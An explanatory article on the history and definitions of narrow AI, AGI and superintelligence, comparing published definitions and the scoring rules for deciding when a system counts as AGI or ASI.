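# AGI, Superintelligence and Convergence as Stages of AI Development

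## The stages and where the words came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) name two levels of ability that AI systems might reach. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work, and ASI is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Many accounts place "narrow" AI below these two and treat the three as successive stages of the technology. The terms are older than this three-stage account, and most of the people who introduced them did so for other purposes.

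### The basic terms

Narrow AI handles one kind of task. For example, a program that predicts how many loaves a small bakery will sell on Saturday may make that forecast better than the owner, but it cannot answer the phone.

AGI is AI that matches a specified human standard across a specified, broad range of cognitive tasks. For example, a single system could keep a bakery's books, negotiate with its flour supplier and work out what a new food-safety law requires, about as well as a capable employee. Authors disagree about which human and which tasks to use as the standard.

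Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would out-think the best bakers, food chemists, economists and negotiators. Some authors compare it with the best individual, others with whole organisations.

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys in which researchers ask AI experts for forecasts. It means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some authors use a less demanding definition. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the history of these terms in the newsletter jasmi.news, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same initials for AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

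The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by its effects on society, whatever its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI with at least as big an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, according to the summary on AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety. A system that automated enough of science or industry could qualify even if it couldn't run the bakery.

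### Good's argument and Vinge's Singularity

The superhuman level was defined decades before anyone wrote of AGI. The British statistician I. J. Good gave talks on machine intelligence in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the resulting paper in May 1964, according to an acknowledgement reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later writers often date the paper to 1965, the copyright year on its Virginia Tech reprint.

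Almost thirty years later the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the central passage, which runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
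4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

By definition, such a machine could out-design people, but the explosion also requires that improvements not get harder faster than the designers get better. If each generation of machines builds a successor that is 10% more capable, ability grows more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, ability levels off about 21% above where it started. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the passage gives no reason to expect the first pattern over the second. The essay on jasmi.news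 raises a practical version of the same doubt, which is that AI research also takes collaboration, time and physical resources, and raw ability may not remove those limits.

The argument also doesn't require a machine that meets the whole definition. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the process, even if it were bad at poetry or diplomacy. AISafety.info lists the term "seed AI" for an AI skilled enough at programming AI to start self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence. Such a system might not count as AGI when the process begins.

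Good's passage contains no human-level stage and goes straight to a machine far more intelligent than any human. He thought such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

Vinge placed a human-level stage before greater-than-human intelligence. He observed that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether a machine could equal a human, and he had little doubt that if one could, people could build more intelligent machines shortly afterwards. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed piece on the idea to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

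Vinge also described routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might join with computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. Amplification could produce superhuman intelligence without anyone building a human-level machine first.

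### How "AGI" and "superintelligence" spread

The people who popularised "AGI" wanted a term that contrasted with narrow AI. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on systems with broad abilities and needed a title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. He explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

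The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a rival term, "strong AI", for much the same thing and contrasted it with "narrow AI". Goertzel disliked "strong AI" because its natural opposite is "weak AI", which he thought needlessly insulted the builders of a chess machine as good as Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase for a thesis about whether programs can have minds. He also had reservations about "general", since no real system is good at everything. Goertzel gives 2005 as the year the book appeared, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularising of the term "AGI" to 2007.

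Goertzel found out some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared about the systems' practical use and did not require them to be conscious.

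Gubrud's definition includes the words "or surpass", so his AGI has no upper limit. Goertzel likewise described his book as covering abilities at the human level and beyond. His early definition, which jasmi.news quotes, does not mention human performance. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including ones the system did not know about when it was built. So "AGI" began as a word for a kind of AI. The narrower use, for AI at the human level with something else above it, seems to have come later.

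Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields it lists include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. One of its section headings gives the order of the stages: "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence".

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. AIs would help build better AIs, as in Good's loop but starting from a lower level of ability. Funding would grow, because each improvement near the human level would be worth more than the last. Engineers could copy a skill from one system to another without repeating the training. Faster chips would also speed up AIs without any change to their software. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, a human-level program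 runs eight times as fast after four and a half years. Bostrom called a mind with human abilities and much greater speed a "weak superintelligence".

The hardware argument is the most concrete of these, but it relies on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. In the same paper, Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive value beyond about fifteen years. The feedback loop between AIs and AI research is more important to the case, but like Good's argument, it leaves open whether the gains diminish.

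Bostrom was more confident about the order of the stages than about their dates. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. A year later, in his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he wrote that human-level AI might take centuries, but he still expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* became the standard reference on the subject. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

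The popular account of AI development runs from "narrow" to "general" to "super". Springer Nature Communities' *From ANI to AGI and ASI*, a post on a publisher's site for researchers, is a typical example, and calls artificial narrow intelligence, AGI and ASI "three major stages". The history suggests that people assembled this sequence from separate terms that do not quite fit together. The step from narrow to general widens the range of tasks a system can do, whereas the step from general to super raises how well it does them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is both narrow and superhuman (a domain superintelligence), and the sequence has no obvious separate stage for it above ordinary narrow AI.

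### Three claims behind any ladder of stages

Anyone who describes the future of AI as a ladder assumes, often without saying so, that the levels are distinct, that they come in a fixed order, and that observers can recognise each level when AI reaches it. One of these assumptions can be true while another is false. The colours of a rainbow, for example, have a fixed order but no borders between them.

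The levels are distinct only if most systems fall clearly into one of them. That would happen if the abilities that make up general intelligence tended to arrive together. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, instead expected a messy series of small improvements that would gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. AISafety.info likewise expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others. This unevenness is usually called "jaggedness", and jasmi.news gives an example: AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". A chatbot that translates, writes code and summarises contracts is also hard to place, because it is plainly not confined to one task, yet few people would trust it to run a whole bakery.

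The border between AGI and ASI is also unclear, because a human-level program that runs a thousand times faster than a person thinks is already superhuman in one sense. Vinge doubted that speed alone amounts to much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would produce any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. Whether the fast human-level program counts as AGI or ASI depends on how much one agrees with him.

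The claim that AGI will come before ASI is partly true by definition. If ASI exceeds humans at nearly everything and AGI only has to equal them over a broad range, then a system that meets the ASI standard will normally meet the AGI standard as well. The empirical claim is that there will be a noticeable period in which AI is generally human-level but not yet far beyond it. Bostrom's feedback loop would make that period short. Gubrud doubted that it would happen at all. He thought it realistic to expect AI systems to evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". He argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably already surpass human capability, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

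Vinge expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it while adjusting some parameters, but he does not seem to have thought that anyone could miss it afterwards. The jasmi.news essay predicts that some company will announce AGI, everyone will argue about whether it counts, and the outside world will look much as it did the day before. It is responding to a friend's assurance that people will know AGI when they see it. If the essay is right, better measurements would not settle the argument, because people would be applying different definitions to the same system. They could still agree to fix a threshold for AGI in a contract or a law, just as most legal systems fix an age of adulthood even though nobody matures overnight.

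### Convergence, AGI-first and ASI-first

Three further labels, convergence, AGI-first and ASI-first, are far less established than AGI and ASI and have no standard definitions. Convergence is a proposed stage after AGI and ASI, and writers differ on what would converge with what. AGI-first is the view, or the plan, that broad human-level ability arrives before superhuman ability. ASI-first is the view, or the plan, that superhuman ability arrives first, or arrives without a pause at broad human-level ability. Vinge's earlier idea of closely joining people and computers resembles one possible reading of convergence, but he proposed it as a way to reach superhuman intelligence, whereas a convergence stage would come afterwards.

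## Deciding what counts as AGI

Whether AI spends a noticeable time at the human level before going far beyond it depends partly on where that level is set. The working definition of AGI above leaves both the human standard and the range of tasks open. Turning it into a usable test requires deciding which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how often it must succeed, how much it must do without help, what it may cost, and whether it must be doing the work or merely be able to. Because AI systems can do very well on some tasks and very badly on others, the test also needs a way to combine those results.

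### Five published definitions

The best-known definition of AGI, from the AI company OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not kept to that wording, and its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that year put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

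Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Its columns are "narrow" and "general", and its rows are levels of performance. "Emerging" AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The team rated ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" and knew of no general system above that level. They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI. The grid can also classify a chess program that beats every grandmaster as superhuman but narrow, a category missing from the sequence from narrow to general to super.

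*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It scores AI systems on ten domains taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on test results. The domains are worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10% for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9% for knowledge, 7% for reasoning, 6% for hearing, 4% each for working memory, retrieval and vision, 3% for speed and 0% for storing new memories.

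In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) objects that "human-level" is unclear about which humans and which capabilities are meant. He defines AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A table of terms in the essay's web chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* divides AGI into three grades. Weak AGI performs a range of tasks at the average human level, partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI autonomously performs roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or above. In 2025 there were already examples of weak AGI but none of full AGI.

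Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard in *From AGI to ASI*. They define an AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

### Which tasks count

Defining AGI by paid work is attractive because statisticians already measure such work in hours and wages, and because many people care about AI mainly for its effect on jobs. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as making art or understanding other people's feelings, may have no well-defined economic value. The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose office work makes up 40% of an economy's hours but 60% of its wages. A system that can do all of the office work and none of the physical work can do most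 of the economy's work measured by wages, but less than half measured by hours.

Physical work is a choice of its own. The charter's wording seems to include it, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant it to, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They suggest that physical skill makes a system more general but should not be a condition for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". On the other side, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. (Marcus later co-wrote the ten-domain paper, which has no kitchen in it.)

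Counting physical abilities can halve a system's score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability and half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. A system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 0.5 out of 1. The same system would lose no points for lacking hands on the ten-domain score. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch, smell, movement and three others of the sixteen broad human abilities that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes from the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

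Several authors say an AGI must be able to learn. Morris and colleagues call this ability essential because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. An AI assistant at a bakery that had no long-term memory might write excellent letters to suppliers, but someone would have to give it the new price list again every morning. Morris and colleagues would also test whether a system knows when to ask for help.

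Researchers who start from psychology still end up with different lists. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also chose ten faculties, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics 10% of the total score and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, 2%. An AI that was very good at mathematics but poor at understanding people would therefore do better on their list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends their list on the grounds that psychologists settled the domains in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones where a favoured system does badly. This defence doesn't cover the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose themselves, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

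### Which people to compare it with

For a specialised task, the median adult is a very low standard. If one adult in fifty reads Danish, the median adult reads none, and a system that recognised two Danish words would beat that person. To reach the median of adults who can read Danish, it would have to read better than half of them. Morris and colleagues use this higher standard, comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Genewein and colleagues equate their own "median human-level" with "Competent AGI", but the two standards differ greatly on any task that most adults never learned, such as payroll or contract law.

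The argument for using the median adult as the benchmark for AGI is that ordinary people are the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, even though most of them could not do payroll. The argument for using skilled adults is practical, because a business that needs a bookkeeper hires someone who can already do bookkeeping.

As a middle course, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real tasks draw on knowledge that people mostly get at school. This would exclude about 9% of people aged 25 and over in the United States, according to 2022 Census Bureau figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). "Well-educated adult" is harder to define. If it meant someone with a bachelor's degree, it would cover 37% of that population, and the median person, who has some college education but no degree, would not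 qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they do not mean a degree, and that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on their list. Such a person may be rare, but it is hard to know how rare because, as Burnell and colleagues complain, existing tests, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Why "human level" is not one point

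Even when everyone agrees on a reference group, almost none of the people in it are average at everything. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would, but human abilities tend to go together. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would rise to one in eleven, so a system that scored above the median on all ten would still do what roughly nine in ten people cannot.

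The correlation also helps explain why the idea of a general level of ability works fairly well for people and badly for AI. If a colleague writes clearly and calculates quickly, one can guess that she will remember last week's meeting, whereas GPT-5 could do both and would not have remembered it.

People also specialise, so no individual outperforms other humans at most work. A baker, for example, is better than a lawyer at baking but worse at legal work. OpenAI's charter compares AI with "humans" at most economically valuable work. If "humans" means whoever does each job at present, the standard is a whole workforce of specialists. Morris and colleagues match the charter to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile, which fits that reading.

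The human standard also depends on tools. A bookkeeper does better with a spreadsheet than with a pencil, and Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance rises as technology improves. They fix the standard at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans. Burnell and colleagues would test the AI as a whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. They admit that a person with a calculator would then count as more intelligent than the same person without one.

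Web search is a harder case because if a system can look up historical events during a test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search as a workaround that hides weak recall. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants the date of a battle, but it matters more for things that nobody wrote down, such as a regular customer's complaint last Tuesday.

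Finally, people do much of their work in groups. A bakery's annual accounts may require the owner, a bookkeeper and a tax adviser, none of whom could produce them alone. Most definitions of AGI use an individual as the standard, and Genewein and colleagues reserve large groups of experts for their definition of ASI. Aguirre's full AGI is much closer to the group standard. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence and compares it to the combined intelligence of many top experts. One author's AGI can therefore overlap with another's superintelligence.

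### How often it must succeed, and on how many tasks

A percentile compares a system with people but doesn't measure how often the system is right. If most professional bakers sometimes mislabel an allergen, a system at their median will too, and that isn't reliable enough for a customer with a nut allergy. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and it doesn't catch them. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a complex task, so a definition should also specify whether one success is enough.

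In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a system which writes code or does mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

They are less definite about how much of the range a system must cover. Their levels require a given performance on "most" tasks. Later in the paper, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and decline to name a figure. A share below 100% is reasonable, since no person can do everything. They also note that it is easier to show that a system is not an AGI than to show that it is, because one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

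*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that the grid recognises only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five, so that a system that can do half of what people do can be placed between the two, although each added level needs its own boundary.

### Autonomy, cost and deployment

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. Aguirre includes it in his definition of AGI because he thinks the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence would let companies replace people wholesale. Morris and colleagues rate it on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. They point out that people could develop an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. A definition could reconcile these positions by requiring that a system be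 able to work alone, whether or not anyone allows it to. Hendrycks and colleagues do not require independent action, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises their definition for leaving it unclear whether answering prompts well is enough to count as AGI.

None of the five definitions includes a price limit, but the survey term HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. The argument for a price limit is that AGI could otherwise exist for years and affect almost nobody's job, though a limit would make the definition depend on chips, competition and wages as well as on what a system can do.

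Adding a price limit to a definition of AGI may not delay its date by long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends in hardware and algorithms continued, and they consider this estimate conservative. If a system did a bookkeeper's annual work for $1 million, the same work would cost $62,500 after two years at that rate. In this example, a definition with a price limit near a bookkeeper's salary would date AGI about two years later than one without.

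One advantage of requiring a system to be deployed, meaning that people are using it, before it counts as AGI is that real customers expose failures that tests miss. Morris and colleagues argue against this requirement because legal, ethical or safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. They prefer to judge a system by what it could do, but they acknowledge that its performance in use can fall short of that. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" on the quality of its pictures, yet thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best results.

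Money is a poor substitute for either measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Share of the range | Autonomy | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Most | Required | Unclear |
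| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Non-physical tasks, including learning | Median of adults with the skill | Most, exact share left open | On a separate scale | Ability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | All | Not required | Ability |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Intellectual tasks | Experts | Roughly all | Required | Ability |
| Genewein and colleagues | Cognitive tasks | Median human | Most | Not specified | Ability |

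### Combining uneven results

Suppose a system scores at the 99th percentile of humans for knowledge, writing and mathematics, the 40th for dealing with people and the 20th for learning on the job. These numbers are invented, but such uneven abilities are typical of recent AI. If the pass mark is the 50th percentile, the human median, then whether the system counts as AGI depends on the scoring rule.

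| Rule | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (add the scores, divide by five) | 71.4 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (multiply them, take the fifth root) | about 60 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean (five divided by the sum of 1/score) | about 47 | No |
| Minimum | 20 | No |
| Most domains reach the median | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Every domain reaches the median | 3 of 5 | No |

The arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, the geometric and harmonic means allow less of this, and the minimum allows none. The right choice depends on the work. For a translation agency that needs only good writing and wide knowledge, the two weak scores hardly matter. Running a bakery for a month takes all five abilities, and the weakest one may determine how well the system does.

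The result of counting domains depends on how the tester divides them. If the tester splits learning on the job into learning facts and learning procedures, and the system scores 20 on both, it reaches the median in three of six domains, which is no longer most of them. Requiring only a simple majority also produces an odd result on the Levels of AGI grid. Three of the system's original five scores are at the 99th percentile, so it would count as "Exceptional AGI" even though four in five people learn on the job better than it does. Morris and colleagues can avoid this by requiring a much higher share of tasks or by making learning compulsory.

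Even the mean is less reliable than it looks, because percentiles are not evenly spaced. On a bell curve, going from the 90th to the 99th percentile takes a much bigger improvement than going from the 50th to the 59th. If one converts the five percentiles into distances from the average, takes their mean and converts it back to a percentile, the system is at about the 88th percentile instead of the 71st.

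The five definitions also differ on this profile. The system would probably count as AGI under the definition from Genewein and colleagues, which requires median performance on most tasks. It would not meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, and it would fall well short of full AGI in Aguirre's table. The charter's definition can't be applied until someone works out how much paid work depends on the two weak abilities.

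Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies the same reasoning to the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues add up their domain scores, which amounts to taking a mean, and Fourati objects that a total failure in one domain can then disappear behind successes elsewhere. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

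Here the *s* values are the domain scores and *n* is the number of domains. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest domain score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (a point more than in the original paper) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

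The exact figures deserve some caution. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. A replacement ten times as large would have raised the 16% to about 20%. Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident.

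The criticism applies to scores below 100% but doesn't affect the definition itself. A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain, in which case the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all equal. The problem arises when people read 57% as "a bit over halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

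### When a vague threshold is good enough

Even with so many choices open, the word "AGI" can be useful, as many words without sharp borders are. Nobody can name the minute when rush hour begins, but people still plan their journeys around it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports Altman's 2024 remark that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably not even agree on the year. Genewein and colleagues argue that intelligence is a continuum and that they need no precise threshold for AGI, as long as AGI and ASI are far enough apart. *Keep the Future Human* defends naming levels even where the names are reductive, because they mark important changes in what AI does to society.

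This reply is right about some cases and wrong about others. One way to tell which is to apply each reasonable precise definition of the word and see whether the verdict changes. A system at the 20th percentile in all five domains fails every rule in the table above, and a system at the 95th in all five passes every one, so vagueness doesn't matter for either. It also matters little for Genewein and colleagues' comparison, because the two levels they compare are far apart. It does matter for the system with scores of 99, 99, 99, 40 and 20, because the rules give different verdicts even though everyone knows its scores.

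Some of the disagreement also comes from people using "AGI" for different things. A person who counts physical work and a person who doesn't would still disagree if each defined the term precisely.

When the dispute really is about where to draw the border, we can estimate how much the choice matters. Suppose the two weak scores in the example rise by ten percentile points a year while the others stay the same. The system would then count as AGI today by the mean, within about three months by the harmonic mean, and in three years by the minimum. That spread is acceptable for someone planning a country's schools for the next thirty years, but not for two companies whose contract ends on the day AGI arrives.

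## Deciding what counts as superintelligence

Defining ASI involves most of the same choices as defining AGI, such as which tasks count and how often the system must succeed. It also requires deciding how far the AI must surpass people, and whether "people" means individuals or whole organisations. Testing for ASI is harder than testing for AGI because there may be nobody who knows the right answers.

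### Individuals, organisations and humanity

Bostrom's 1998 definition compares the AI with the best human brains in practically every field. The top row of the Levels of AGI grid also compares AI with individuals, and requires a system to outperform all of them. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, under which an ASI exceeds large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that group in at most about a tenth of the time.

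The date matters because a group allowed to use any technology could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no AI could ever beat the group.

The same system can meet one of the two standards and not the other. Suppose that designing a new passenger aircraft takes 20,000 engineers ten years, or 200,000 years of individual work. An AI system that is much better than the best living specialist at aerodynamics, engines, flight software and practically everything else, and works fifty times as fast as a person, meets Bostrom's definition. But if only one copy can run at a time, it may need 4,000 years to design the aircraft, while the standard set by Genewein and colleagues would allow about one year. It could still meet their standard if 4,000 copies shared the work without slowing each other down, or if its ideas were good enough to make most of the work unnecessary.

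Larger groups don't do better at every task. Ten thousand poets would probably write a worse sonnet together than the best of them would alone. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by comparing the ASI with either the best individual or a group of the ideal size, whichever does better. For a sonnet, that would be the best individual, which is also Bostrom's comparison.

Comparing an AI with all humans together could mean asking whether it does each task better than humanity could by putting its best people on it, which is close to the standard in *From AGI to ASI*. It could also mean asking whether the AI gets more done in total than eight billion people do. A system that could design better aircraft than any manufacturer, but could run only ten such projects at once, would fail the total-output test because it had too few computers, however intelligent it was.

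Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected this partly because it could set the bar much higher, since people might still improve the performance of AI that is already well above human level. They also mention a level between their AGI and their ASI, for systems that perform at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They think such a system would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, although it is roughly what Aguirre calls full AGI.

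### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. One of these, a speed superintelligence, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*. A bookkeeper's mind running a thousand times faster would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, but it could not make a five-year drug trial finish any sooner.

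A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. No single member has to be brilliant. A collective suits work that divides easily, such as checking a million contracts, and helps less with a long argument in which each step depends on the one before. Companies and scientific communities count as existing systems, so the bar Bostrom sets here is closer to an organisation's performance than to an individual's. Genewein and colleagues describe a large team of AGIs as one route from AGI to ASI.

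A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, so it can have ideas that people could not reach even with more time or more colleagues. Vinge's dog has speed without quality, because its mind runs very fast but still produces no human insight. The aircraft designer above had quality and some speed but could not form a collective.

It isn't clear how far one form of superintelligence can replace another. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests a research project to list the problems that a speed superintelligence would solve better than a collective one, and the reverse. Until someone has a good answer, a claim that a system is superintelligent because it is fast, or because there are a million copies of it, depends on the kind of problem.

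### What companies mean by the word

Technology companies often use "superintelligence" more loosely. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that it was probably still years away and defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Read literally, this definition is stricter than Bostrom's "practically every field", but it doesn't specify which humans the AI must surpass or by how much.

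On the day of that call Zuckerberg also published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, about an assistant that would know its users deeply and help them achieve their goals and be better friends. He didn't specify how capable an assistant must be to count as a superintelligence, and an AI could be a superb assistant without being better at economics than the best economists. In 2026 he said Meta was on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people, as reported in exchange4media's *Meta on track for personal superintelligence*. That is a forecast about a product, and Meta could fulfil it without building anything Bostrom would call superintelligent.

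Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, begins *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) with a more conventional definition, describing AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that. Microsoft plans to build something different, a "humanist superintelligence" that would mostly stay within particular domains and have real restrictions on its autonomy.

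His main example is "medical superintelligence", which he expects to perform at expert level across the full range of diagnosis. Expert-level performance in one field would not reach the "Superhuman" row in the narrow column of the Levels of AGI grid. But he reports that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, compared with about 20% for the best human doctors. On those figures, MAI-DxO may be a domain superintelligence for this kind of puzzle. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems from ASI, including AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

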